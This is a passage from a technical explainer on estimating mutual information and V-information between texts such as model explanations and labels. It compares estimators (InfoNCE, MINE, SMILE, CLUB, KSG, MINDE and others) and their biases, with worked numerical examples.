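Two changes reduce the computation. First, Poole and colleagues note that because the ideal critic is the same for every K, a critic can be trained on small batches and evaluated on large ones. Second, the evaluation does not have to score every input against every explanation. Scoring a thousand held-out inputs against the same 163,000 explanations takes 163 million scores, which is feasible with a separable critic. The additional explanations do not need inputs of their own, as long as they come from the same source and the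 critic was not trained on them. However, a critic trained on small batches may never have learned to distinguish the correct explanation from the highest-scoring of 163,000 others.

### Which wrong candidates to use

The wrong candidates, called negatives, determine what InfoNCE measures. The test compares the distribution of the true partner with the distribution that supplies the negatives, which gives the MI only if the negatives are random draws from all explanations.

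With random negatives, a critic can often identify the matching explanation from its topic alone. If the input is about a guitarist and 63 of the 64 explanations are about dogs, kitchens and football, the critic can find the match without using any information about why the sentences contradict each other. A shared topic is shared information, so the estimate isn't wrong, but a high relevance score may mostly reflect topic.

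Hard negatives are wrong candidates that resemble the true partner. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech with negatives from different sources, then tested how well its features identified speech sounds. When the negatives came only from other recordings, accuracy was 57.3 percent if those recordings were by various speakers and 64.6 percent if they were by the same speaker. The gap probably arises because the network can reject negatives from other speakers by voice, so it has less need to learn the sounds. When negatives could also come from the current recording, the gap was small, with 64.6 percent for various speakers and 65.5 percent for the same speaker.

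*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* extends InfoNCE to negatives drawn from a restricted region of difficult cases, and shows that the result can still be a lower bound on MI. An input's topic is a function of the input, so the MI is the sum of what the explanation reveals about the topic and what it reveals about the input once the topic is known. Negatives that share the input's topic measure only the second part, so the result is still a lower bound on the total. If a million equally likely inputs are spread evenly over a thousand topics, and each explanation identifies its input, each part is 6.9 nats. The score is therefore expected to drop after a switch to hard negatives, and scores from studies with different negatives are not comparable.

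Artificial hard negatives can inflate the score. If the negatives are made by editing the true explanation, for example by swapping a word or inserting "not", the edited sentences may be slightly awkward. A critic can then learn to choose the most natural sentence without using the input, and it would reach a high score even for explanations that had nothing to do with their inputs. A simple test is to replace every input's vector with the same constant vector and retrain the critic. If the score stays high, it comes from the editing.

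Deleting duplicates from a batch may help during training, but in evaluation it is a similar mistake. Suppose every explanation is one of three equally common stock sentences, each fitting a third of the inputs. The true MI is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. In a batch of 64, about 21 of the negatives are identical to the true partner. A perfect critic divides its probability among all the copies, and the estimate is 1.08 nats, which is nearly right. If the copies are deleted so that no identical sentence counts as a wrong answer, the true partner is the only sentence of its kind left. The critic then identifies it every time, and the estimate rises to ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so it is no longer a lower bound on the MI.

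### Negatives that share a context

To estimate the conditional MI I(A;B|C) with InfoNCE, one draws negatives only from examples with the same value of C as the positive pair. Because C is then the same for all the candidates, the critic cannot use it to identify the positive pair.

For explanations, the label is a useful choice of C. Zhu and Rudzicz gave ChatGPT the label when they asked for explanations, so the label may be revealed in many of them. Revealing it can raise the relevance score by up to 1.10 nats, because it rules out inputs with the other two labels. This contribution disappears if each explanation is compared only with inputs that have the same label, which leaves I(X;E|Y), the information about the input beyond the label.

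Chains of thought allow a stricter version, because a model can answer the same question many times. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* estimates the MI between a model's chain of thought and its output, given the prompt, and uses the value for each response as a reward in training. To apply InfoNCE to this quantity, one would sample several chains and outputs for the same prompt and have the critic match each chain to its output. Taking the negatives from other prompts would be a serious error, because the critic could then match a chain about trains to an answer about trains, and the score would be high even if the chain had no bearing on which answer the model gave.

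If the model gives the same answer every time, all the candidates are identical and the estimate is correctly 0. If the model gives three answers equally often and the chain always determines which one, the true value is 1.10 nats. With eight samples per prompt the ceiling is 2.08 nats, but even a perfect critic would return only 0.96 on average, because several of the eight answers are usually the same.

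The conditional version needs several pairs for each context, which is a problem for most collections of explanations. In e-SNLI, each pair of sentences has a single label, so this method cannot estimate I(Y;E|X). It can only condition on something coarser that many examples share, such as the label, the topic or the premise.

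## Other estimators and the limits they share

Most other estimators do not have InfoNCE's ceiling of ln K, but they have high variance, are not guaranteed to give a lower bound, or depend on an accurate model of the texts.

### Donsker–Varadhan, MINE and NWJ

Let T be a critic's score for a pair on a logarithmic scale, so that exp(T) corresponds to the score in InfoNCE. The Donsker–Varadhan bound holds for any bounded T:

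I(X;E) ≥ (average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of exp(T) over random pairs).

The last term corrects the scale. If every score exp(T) is ten times the true density ratio, the first term is ln 10 too high, and the last term subtracts ln 10. The two sides are equal when T is the PMI plus any constant.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) used a neural network for T in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* and called the method MINE. Each training step takes a batch of true pairs, shuffles the explanations to make random pairs, computes the two averages and adjusts the network to raise the bound. In their tests on normally distributed data, MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method both matched the true MI between single numbers, but MINE was clearly better for 20-dimensional vectors.

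Taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the estimate. Suppose the true average of exp(T) is 1, but half the batches give 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The mean of −ln is then 0.14 instead of 0, so the estimate is 0.14 nats too high. The lower bound holds for the true averages, but small batches can push the estimate above it. The same effect biases the gradients used in training. Belghazi and colleagues reduce that bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient with a moving average over many batches.

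The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(X;E) ≥ (average of T over true pairs) − (average of exp(T − 1) over random pairs).

This is the inequality behind the proof for InfoNCE, with g = exp(T − 1). Batch averages estimate both terms without bias, so for a fixed critic the result stays a lower bound on average. However, the bound does not correct for errors in the scale of g. It drops by 0.31 nats if g is twice the true density ratio everywhere, and by 6.7 nats if g is ten times the ratio. Belghazi and colleagues point out that, for the same critic, the NWJ bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

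### Why rare large values dominate

Both bounds need the average of an exponentiated score over random pairs, and a few very rare pairs can determine almost all of that average. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with its own explanation, so the MI is 13.8 nats. The density ratio is a million for a matching pair and 0 for any other. A random pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the true average ratio is 1.

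With 10,000 random pairs and a perfect critic, no pair matches in 99 percent of samples, and the average is 0. The NWJ estimate is then 14.8 nats, and the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is infinite. In almost all the remaining samples, one pair matches, the average is 100, and the NWJ estimate is −85.2 nats. The mean NWJ estimate over many samples is the correct 13.8 nats, but no single sample gives that value.

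Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this happens whenever the MI is high. With a perfect critic, the variance of the average density ratio over n independent random pairs is at least

(exp(I) − 1)/n.

The variance of the ratio over random pairs equals its average over true pairs minus 1, which is at least exp(I) − 1 by Jensen's inequality. Averaging the ratio over n independent random pairs divides this variance by n. The variance of the NWJ estimate is at least as large as that of the average ratio, and the same holds for MINE as n becomes large. Keeping the standard deviation of the average ratio to 0.1 therefore takes at least 14,700 random pairs at 5 nats, 2.2 million at 10 nats and 16 million at 12 nats.

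Recombining 2,000 true pairs gives nearly 4 million mismatched ones, which helps reduce variance, though these pairs are not independent. A less accurate critic can also lower the variance, but Song and Ermon note that its bound is looser. The number of candidates InfoNCE needs also grows exponentially with the mutual information.

### SMILE: clipping the ratio

Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits the influence of rare pairs by clipping the exponentiated score:

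(average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of exp(T), clipped to lie between exp(−τ) and exp(τ), over random pairs).

The critic first learns T by classifying pairs as true or random. Clipping applies only in the second term. With τ = 1, a clipped score lies between 0.37 and 2.72, so the standard deviation of its average over 64 independent random pairs is at most 0.15, however high the MI is. In tests on 20-dimensional data, SMILE's variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's, with similar bias.

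SMILE is not a lower bound, despite the "lower-bound" in its full name. In the example with a million inputs, clipping at τ = 5 raises the ratio of every mismatched pair from 0 to 0.0067. The second term then adds about 5 nats instead of 0, so with a perfect critic SMILE returns 18.8 nats when the true value is 13.8.

The second term lies between −τ and τ, so SMILE differs from the critic's average score on true pairs by at most τ. It is almost the same as averaging the critic's estimates of PMI, as InfoNCE-anchor does, when τ is small, and almost the same as MINE when τ is large. SMILE therefore suits cases where the classifier's scores are well calibrated and a stable estimate matters more than a guarantee.

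### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos showed that a better formula cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers every method that returns a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound, meaning one that exceeds the true value in at most a small share of samples, such as 1 percent, whatever the distribution of the data. If each sample has N data points, no such bound can exceed the order of ln N, except in a small share of samples.

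The simplest version concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q, which is the average of ln(p/q) over draws from p. MI is this divergence when p is the distribution of true pairs and q is the distribution of random pairs. Suppose someone knows p exactly and has N draws from q.

1. Construct a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise.
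2. Every outcome has at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence from p to the mixture is at most ln N.
3. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture include none from p, and then nothing distinguishes them from N draws from q.
4. A valid method may exceed ln N in at most 1 percent of samples from the mixture. It can therefore exceed ln N in at most 4 percent of samples from q, however large the divergence from p to q really is.

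With 2,000 draws, the limit is ln 2,000, about 7.6 nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for a method that has only samples from both distributions, and concludes that a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information I needs exp(I) samples.

McAllester and Stratos acknowledge that this setting is awkward for MI because nobody knows the distribution of true pairs. For a method that may use N pairs in any way, they prove a weaker limit of 2 ln N + 5, or 20.2 nats for 2,000 pairs. MI cannot exceed the entropy H(X), so a lower bound on MI is also a lower bound on entropy. But N texts without repeats, like the 10,000 sentences in the earlier example, could come from a set of texts whose size is only a constant multiple of N², and whose entropy is therefore about 2 ln N plus a constant. The 7.6-nat limit therefore applies to methods that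 rely on 2,000 independent random pairs, not to every possible use of 2,000 explanations.

The theorem contradicts the MINE paper's claim that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the quantity being averaged. That quantity is exp(T), but the proof used the range of T. If T can reach 12, exp(T) can reach about 163,000.

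A guarantee that entropy is high would also have to rule out hidden regularities. Texts that look highly varied might follow a short rule that no existing model has found, and their entropy would then be small. McAllester and Stratos compare such a guarantee to a proof that no superintelligent predictor exists.

### What the theorem leaves open

The limit hardly matters for informativeness, because the MI with three labels is at most 1.10 nats. The relevance score is the one at risk, and several options remain for it.

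One way around the limit is to know the distribution of the inputs. If a researcher draws inputs uniformly at random from a list of a million, H(X) is exactly ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A model can assign each input on the list a probability given the explanation. If its average log loss on held-out pairs is 2 nats, the MI is at least 11.8 nats, apart from sampling error. A few thousand pairs can be enough to estimate this bound if the loss has a modest upper limit. The theorem does not apply because the bound isn't distribution-free.

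*Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for MINE under other assumptions about the distributions. The bounds include the error from using a network of finite size, but the assumptions are hard to check for text.

An estimator can also avoid the limit by giving up the guarantee. Ryu and colleagues note that plug-in estimators, which average the critic's estimates of PMI, do this. They also say that the limit applies to SMILE, but the example above shows that SMILE can exceed the true MI even with a perfect critic, so it is not the kind of bound the theorem covers.

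Foresti and colleagues go further and argue that the samples needed grow exponentially with MI for every estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution. In their example, one variable is a number between 0 and 1, and the other is which of n equal intervals contains it. The MI is ln n, and seeing every interval takes at least n samples. The example makes the claim plausible but does not prove it for every estimator.

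### CLUB: an upper bound, if the model is good

The theorem limits lower bounds only. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound for use in training that aims to reduce MI:

(average of ln p(e|x) over true pairs) − (average of ln p(e|x) over random pairs).

Here p(e|x) is the true probability of the explanation given the input. The excess over the MI is the average of ln p(e) − ln p(e|x) over random pairs. The excess is never negative, because p(e) is the average of p(e|x) over inputs and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if the input and the explanation are independent.

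CLUB can greatly overestimate mutual information. In the earlier table of "not" and contradictions, one label is 80 percent likely when the word is present, and the other is 80 percent likely when it is absent. CLUB gives 0.42 nats, more than twice the true value of 0.19. If some explanations are impossible for some inputs, CLUB is infinite.

The true conditional probability of human-written explanations is unknown, so a trained model q(e|x) has to replace it, and the bound can then fail. In the example, the estimate is 0 with a model that learned nothing and gives both labels 50 percent, and 0.12 with a model that gives the likelier label 60 percent. Both estimates are below the true value. With an overconfident model that gives the likelier label 90 percent, the estimate is 0.66.

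Cheng and colleagues show that the result remains an upper bound as long as the joint distribution implied by the model is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true pairs as to the random pairs. Otherwise, the estimate falls short of the MI by less than ε, the model's average KL divergence from the true conditional distribution. For text, ε is unknown, because computing it would require the true conditional entropy.

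Later work sometimes drops the condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a paper on models that rate language models' responses, states the bound for any conditional model, but the 50 percent model above is a counterexample.

CLUB is useful for showing that explanations reveal little about something, such as who wrote them, because a lower bound cannot show that. A low CLUB estimate counts as evidence only if the conditional model has been shown to predict well, since a model that ignores its input always gives an estimate of 0.

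### Difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos suggest the difference-of-entropies estimator (DoE), which uses I(X;E) = H(X) − H(X|E) and estimates each entropy by the loss of a trained model. One model predicts the input without the explanation, and another predicts it from the explanation. The estimate is the first model's loss minus the second's, both measured on held-out texts.

Each loss is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, but the difference between the losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI. If the loss is 3 nats too high for the model of the input alone and 5 nats too high for the conditional model, the MI estimate is 2 nats too low. If the errors are reversed, the estimate is 2 nats too high.

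DoE has the advantage of averaging losses rather than exponentials. If losses lie between 0 and 100 nats, 2,000 held-out texts are enough to estimate each model's average loss to within about 3 nats with 95 percent confidence, however high the MI is. Using four times as many texts halves this margin.

In a test on 128-dimensional normal data with a true MI of 106.3 nats, DoE gave an estimate of 104.2 and MINE gave 34.6. McAllester and Stratos used the true value to choose every method's settings. That value is unknown for real data, so the results there would probably be worse. DoE also used a simple family of distributions that suited the data, although a wrong family gave nearly the same result.

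They then applied DoE to text, using a language model and a translation model. It gave 54.7 bits (37.9 nats) for English–German sentence pairs and 120.3 bits (83.4 nats) for pairs of related news articles. By their theorem, a guaranteed lower bound of 54.7 bits would need at least 14 million pairs, but the training set had 160,000.

Shuffling makes the true MI zero, but the estimates were −2.6 bits for the sentences and −2.4 bits for the articles. These errors of 1.7 to 1.8 nats are small next to 38 or 83 nats, but larger than the whole range of informativeness for three labels. DoE therefore suits relevance if good models of the texts are available. Informativeness needs only the conditional model, because the label frequencies give H(Y) almost exactly.

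### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator, introduced by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, trains no model. It checks whether pairs with similar inputs also have similar explanations. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, comparing inputs and explanations together.
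2. Count the inputs within that distance of its input, n_x.
3. Count the explanations within that distance of its explanation, n_e.

The estimate is roughly the average of ln(kN/(n_x n_e)). With 2,000 pairs and k = 3, n_x n_e would be about 6,000 if the variables were independent, and the estimate would be about 0. If n_x and n_e are both typically 20, the estimate is ln 15, or 2.7 nats. KSG uses the same distance in all three steps because estimating the three entropies separately would leave biases that do not cancel.

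The exact formulas replace the logarithms with the digamma function ψ, which corrects for small counts. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) gives one of the two versions as

ψ(k) − 1/k − (average of ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_e)) + ψ(N),

where the distance limits for the two variables may differ.

Neither n_x nor n_e can be much below k, so KSG estimates also have a ceiling of about ln(N/k), which is 6.5 nats in the example. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that KSG converges to the true MI as the sample grows and bounded its rate of convergence. But in vectors of a thousand numbers, the nearest neighbour is often almost as far away as a random point, and n_x and n_e then include many unrelated texts.

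Repeated pairs are another problem, because the distance to the nearest neighbour becomes zero. Adding a little noise to the vectors separates the copies, but the estimate may then depend on the amount of noise.

KSG needs little compute on data with only a few dimensions, and other estimators rarely do better there. Foresti and colleagues found it accurate to within 0.01 nats on 16-dimensional image embeddings, but with 512 dimensions it did not finish within their time limit. It therefore makes sense to compress text embeddings first, although the result then measures only the information that survives compression. *InfoAtlas* (2026), a pretrained network that estimates MI without training on the new data, also accepts only up to 20 dimensions. For longer vectors, it averages estimates over random projections. Projection cannot increase MI, so this average measures a different and usually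 smaller quantity than the MI of the full vectors.

### Flows and vector copulas

A normalizing flow is a reversible network that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Reversible maps leave MI unchanged, so one can apply one flow to the inputs and another to the explanations, then estimate the MI between the results. If the transformed vectors are jointly normal, their correlations determine the MI. For example, two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have an MI of −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

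But correlations can miss a dependence. Suppose a transformed explanation always has the same size as the input but a random sign. The correlation and the estimate are then both 0, even though the explanation carries a lot of information about the input.

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, allow more complicated dependence. A vector copula describes how two vectors depend on each other after each has become uniformly distributed. It has a density c, and for any pair

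p(x,e) = p(x) p(e) c(u_x, u_e),

where u_x and u_e are the transformed vectors. The PMI is therefore ln c, and the MI is its average.

Their estimator trains one flow for each variable, replaces every transformed number with its rank in the sample, and fits c as a mixture of Gaussian copulas. It doubles the number of components until the fit to held-out data stops improving. In the example with random signs, two components are enough, one with positive correlation and one with negative.

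Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true MI given sufficiently flexible flows, enough components and enough data. The theory also assumes continuous distributions without gaps in their support, which a dataset of a few stock explanations repeated many times violates. A copula fitted to separate data can only underestimate the MI on average if the flows are exact, but may overestimate it if they are not. The method is most promising when there are too few pairs to train a critic and the dependence is fairly simple.

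### Diffusion and MINDE

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Its network estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which noisy data should move to become more probable. (This is unrelated to a critic's score.) *MINDE* (2023) uses such networks to estimate MI. In the conditional version, a network estimates this direction for a noisy input with and without the explanation. If the explanation carries no information about the input, the two directions are the same.

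The estimate adds up the squared differences over all noise levels t:

I(X;E) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² × (average squared difference at t) dt,

where g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. The method needs no random pairs and no exponentiated scores, so it avoids the variance problem of MINE.

A diffusion estimator's errors come from the learned directions and can make the estimate too high or too low. Foresti and colleagues found that diffusion estimators handle high MI better than critics do, but need the most data and tend to overestimate when data are scarce. In their analysis, the number of samples needed grows linearly with the dimension of the vector that receives the noise, so it makes sense to add noise to the shorter vector and condition on the longer one.

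They also found that the noise itself biases the estimate. Training starts at a small positive noise level, so the estimate misses any information that even slight noise destroys. For example, if two numbers are almost identical, most of their MI is in the last decimal places and is lost as soon as noise is added. Starting at a lower noise level recovers more of it but requires more data. MINDE is therefore worth the computation mainly when the MI is high, the information is spread over many dimensions and data are plentiful.

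### Limits that come from the data

Some errors would remain with any of these methods. Foresti and colleagues show that two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats. An error of one millionth in that correlation, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, can change the result greatly, because at high MI small errors in the correlation grow by a factor of about exp(2I). The problem is much milder when the same information is spread over many dimensions, because each correlation is then lower.

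PMI can also vary widely between pairs. If one explanation in ten has a PMI of 12 nats and the rest have 0, the true MI is 1.2 nats and the standard deviation of the PMI is 3.6. Even an estimator that computed every PMI exactly would have a standard error of 0.36 nats with 100 pairs and 0.08 with 2,000. Foresti and colleagues note that in practice this variation may appear as bias, because estimators often fail to learn the rare cases.

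They found no estimator that was best everywhere. The table summarizes how the methods behave on held-out data.

| Estimator | Direction of error | Variance | Ceiling | Data needed | Valid single-pair scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | Low with a weak critic, high with small batches | Grows like exp(I) | None, but a guaranteed value is limited to the order of ln N | Exponential in MI | Yes, after subtracting one constant for all pairs |
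| NWJ | Low on average | Grows like exp(I) | As for MINE | Exponential in MI | Yes, as T − 1, if the critic is accurate |
| SMILE | Either | Limited by τ | None | Enough to calibrate a classifier | Yes, if calibrated |
| CLUB | High with the true conditional, either with a learned one | Moderate | None | Enough for a good conditional model | No |
| DoE | Either | Low, if losses are bounded | None | Enough for two good text models | Yes, if both models are good |
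| KSG | Usually low at high MI | Low in few dimensions | About ln(N/k) | Little in few dimensions, far too much in many | Only roughly, from k neighbours |
| Vector copula | Low if only the copula is too simple, otherwise either | Depends on the spread of PMI | None | Enough for two flows | Yes, if the copula fits |
| MINDE | High with few samples, low if slight noise destroys information | Depends on training | None | The most | No, because squared differences cannot be negative and PMI can |

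## V-information: what a given class of models can use

The methods described so far all estimate MI, which assumes an observer with unlimited skill. V-information replaces this observer with a chosen class of models, the predictive family V. It measures how much better the best model in that class can predict the answer when it has the explanation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Zhu and Rudzicz use it to measure informativeness, which only requires training two classifiers.

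### Definition and procedure

A predictor f in the family receives either an explanation or a null input, written ∅, that says nothing about the label. It returns a probability for every label. The definition has three parts:

- The predictive V-entropy H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −ln f[∅](Y) that any f in V can reach.
- The conditional V-entropy H_V(Y|E) is the lowest average of −ln f[E](Y) that any f in V can reach.
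- The V-information is I_V(E→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E).

If V contains every possible predictor, these are the ordinary entropies, and V-information equals MI.

Xu and colleagues require the family to have a property they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can output a certain distribution over labels, the family must also contain one that outputs that distribution whatever its input. The family then contains a predictor that ignores the explanation and does as well as the best null predictor, so having the explanation can't raise the lowest achievable loss, and V-information is never negative. It is also zero when the explanation and the label are independent.

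In practice, one estimates it as follows:

1. Choose a family, such as linear classifiers on embeddings or a particular language model with all its weights trainable.
2. Train one predictor to give the label from the explanation.
3. Train a second predictor from the same family on the same labels, with every explanation replaced by the null input. For a language model, this is usually an empty string.
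4. For each predictor, keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set.
5. On held-out cases, subtract the second predictor's log-probability of the true label from the first's, and average the differences.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, named the difference for a single case pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(e→y) = ln g′[e](y) − ln g[∅](y),

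where g′ is the predictor with the evidence and g is the null predictor. PVI is to V-information what PMI is to MI.

### A case with three labels

Suppose the three labels are equally common, so the null predictor gives each a probability of 1/3. If the other predictor gives the true label a probability of 0.8 after reading an explanation, the PVI is ln(0.8 × 3) = 0.88 nats. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.1, the PVI is ln(0.1 × 3) = −1.20 nats. The PVI here can't exceed ln 3 = 1.10 nats, because a probability is at most 1.

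PVI has no such limit on the negative side, so confident mistakes can lower the average sharply. Suppose a predictor always gives 0.8 to one label and 0.1 to each of the other two, and its top label is right 80 percent of the time. The average PVI is 0.8 × 0.88 − 0.2 × 1.20, or about 0.46 nats. If the top label were right only 58 percent of the time, the average would be close to zero, although the predictor would still be right much more often than blind guessing.

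A prediction can be correct even when its PVI is negative. If the correct label makes up 90 percent of the cases and the evidence lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the PVI is −0.25 nats, but the model still predicts that label.

### What changes when the observer is limited

Encryption is the standard example of how V-information differs from MI. Encrypting a text leaves its MI with any label unchanged, as the earlier cipher example showed. But for a family of ordinary language classifiers, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the label, and decrypting it brings the V-information back. Computation can therefore increase V-information, although it cannot increase MI, by the data processing inequality.

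An explanation can also make information usable to a model. Take the question "Is 8,051 a prime number?" and the explanation "8,051 = 83 × 97". The question already determines the answer, so the explanation adds no Shannon information about it. But a model that can multiply but can't factor might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each without the explanation, and give the right answer 0.99 with it. This raises the log probability of the right answer by 0.68 nats.

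V-information also depends on direction, whereas MI is the same in both directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so for a family with limited computing power, the primes have much more V-information about the product than the product has about them. A score reported as "the V-information between explanation and label" is therefore incomplete without a statement of which one the models predict.

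Third, V-information depends on the family. Enlarging the family can lower H_V(Y) and H_V(Y|E) but never raise them, so V-information, which is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E), can rise or fall. If both families can reproduce the label frequencies, H_V(Y) is the same for both, and V-information is at least as high for the larger family. Otherwise, it can be lower for the larger family, as the next example shows.

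### Whether V-information bounds mutual information

Zhu and Rudzicz write that V-information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on MI. This is true in general, but it is a lower bound in the case that matters most for informativeness. The best null predictor's loss is the true entropy H(Y) plus some excess, and the best evidence predictor's loss is H(Y|E) plus some excess. Subtracting gives

I_V(E→Y) = I(Y;E) + (null predictor's excess) − (evidence predictor's excess).

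Neither excess can be negative. If the null predictor reaches the true label entropy, its excess is zero and V-information can't exceed MI.

If no predictor in the family matches the label frequencies when the explanation is withheld, V-information can be lower or higher than the MI. Suppose two labels are equally common, the explanation determines the label, and every predictor in the family must give one label a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The MI is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With the explanation, the lowest average loss is 0.01 nats. Without it, the predictor gives 0.99 to the wrong label half the time, for an average loss of 2.31 nats. The V-information is therefore 2.30 nats, more than three times the MI. Adding all other predictors to the family would lower it to 0.69 nats.

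The same problem arises with numerical outcomes. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a fixed error variance, V-information equals the share of variance explained, R², multiplied by the variance of the outcome. Recording the outcome in centimetres instead of metres therefore multiplies the V-information by 10,000 but leaves the MI unchanged.

These results concern the best predictors in a family, but any reported score comes from two trained predictors. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) define Bayesian mutual information as the same difference between two losses, but for predictors that have learned from a particular dataset. They prove that it can't exceed the true MI if the null predictor is at least as close to the true label frequencies, in KL divergence, as the evidence predictor's average prediction. This holds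 because the evidence predictor's average error is at least as large as the error of its averaged prediction.

This condition is weaker than requiring a perfect null predictor, and it is simple to check. Averaging the evidence predictor's probabilities over all held-out explanations gives one fixed distribution over the labels, whose loss on the held-out labels can be compared with the null predictor's. If the null predictor's loss is no higher, the score is a lower bound on MI, apart from sampling error. If it is higher, the null predictor may have inflated the score.

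### Errors from the null predictor

The null predictor only has to learn how common each label is, but its errors raise the score and can make worthless explanations look informative. Errors in the evidence predictor lower the score.

Suppose the three labels are equally common, but training stopped early and the null predictor gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average loss is 1.17 nats instead of 1.10, so every informativeness score is 0.07 nats too high, a large error for a quantity that may be only a few hundredths of a nat. The errors are larger for individual cases. The PVI is 0.41 nats too low for every case with the first label and 0.51 nats too high for every case with the third, so explanations of the third label would seem much better than they are.

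The architecture can cause the same error. A linear classifier without a bias term gives equal probabilities to all labels when its input is a vector of zeros, however it is trained. If three labels make up 80, 10 and 10 percent of the cases, their entropy is 0.64 nats, but the null predictor's loss is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The score can then be up to 0.46 nats too high. This classifier also lacks optional ignorance, because it can't return the label frequencies when it has no input.

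A null input should be the same for every case. Zhu and Rudzicz use a vector of Gaussian noise. A single vector used for the whole dataset works like any other constant, but if each case gets its own random vector, the null predictor can memorise each vector's label. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, even a linear classifier can fit about a thousand random examples perfectly. Its predictions on held-out cases are then confident but random. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a random label and 0.2 to each of the other two, its loss is 1.24 nats, and the informativeness score is 0.14 nats too high.

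It is also a mistake to give the null input to the predictor trained on explanations, because that predictor has never seen an empty text and its output is arbitrary. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) uses PVI to pick difficult examples for fine-tuning language models, but its description swaps the two models. The model trained on the ordinary data receives the null input, and the model trained on null inputs receives the real one. Code that followed this description literally would not compute PVI.

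When Y is a label, the simplest remedy is to use label frequencies instead of training a null predictor. Pimentel and Cotterell count the labels in the training data, add one to each count, and use the resulting shares as the predicted probabilities. With three labels and N training cases, the expected excess loss is about 1/N nats, or 0.001 nats for a thousand cases. The evidence predictor should still come from a family that could reproduce these shares.

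Counting doesn't work if Y is a text, as in *Rethinking Data Selection*, which applies PVI to the probability of a whole output sequence. The null predictor must then be a language model that has learned what the outputs look like in general. Its errors add up over the words and may total many nats, and the ceiling of ln 3 no longer applies.

### Errors from the evidence predictor and the sample

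Xu and colleagues give a sample-size guarantee for V-information. Suppose every log-probability in the family lies between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N cases differs from the true V-information by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise. For many simple families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee doesn't require a number of samples that grows exponentially with MI. It can avoid the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved because it concerns the V-information of a restricted family and isn't a guaranteed lower bound on MI.

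For informativeness, however, the guarantee is too loose to be very useful in practice. If no probability falls below 0.001, B is 6.9. With 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is 0.38 nats, about a third of the range for three labels. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take 14 million cases. R may also be large for a large language model that can memorise its training data.

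The theorem also concerns the lowest loss on the cases used to fit the predictors. Held-out cases allow a simpler error bar. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the PVI has a standard deviation of 0.83 nats, so the average over 2,000 held-out cases has a standard error of 0.02 nats. This standard error accounts for variation in which cases are held out, but not for the possibility that training failed to find the best predictor in the family.

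Overfitting is one way training can fail, and accuracy is a poor indicator of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based, and measured V-information over ten passes through the training data. V-information was lowest at the tenth pass for all four models, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

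A negative estimate may come from overconfidence even when the explanations are good. Suppose a predictor is right in 90 percent of cases, assigns its top label a probability of 0.9, and splits the rest evenly among the other labels. The estimate is 0.70 nats. If further training raises the top label's probability to 0.998 without changing any prediction, accuracy stays at 90 percent but the estimate drops to 0.41. At 0.99998, it is −0.05. This is why the procedure selects the version with the lowest validation loss.

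Estimates can also be negative when the predictor assumes a relationship that doesn't exist. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which the evidence names one of several equally common classes but is independent of the true class. Before seeing any data, their predictor assigns the named class twice the probability of any other. With three classes, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the estimate is −0.06 nats, although the true MI is zero. Enough data would correct these probabilities. One of the estimates in the e-SNLI study is also slightly negative.

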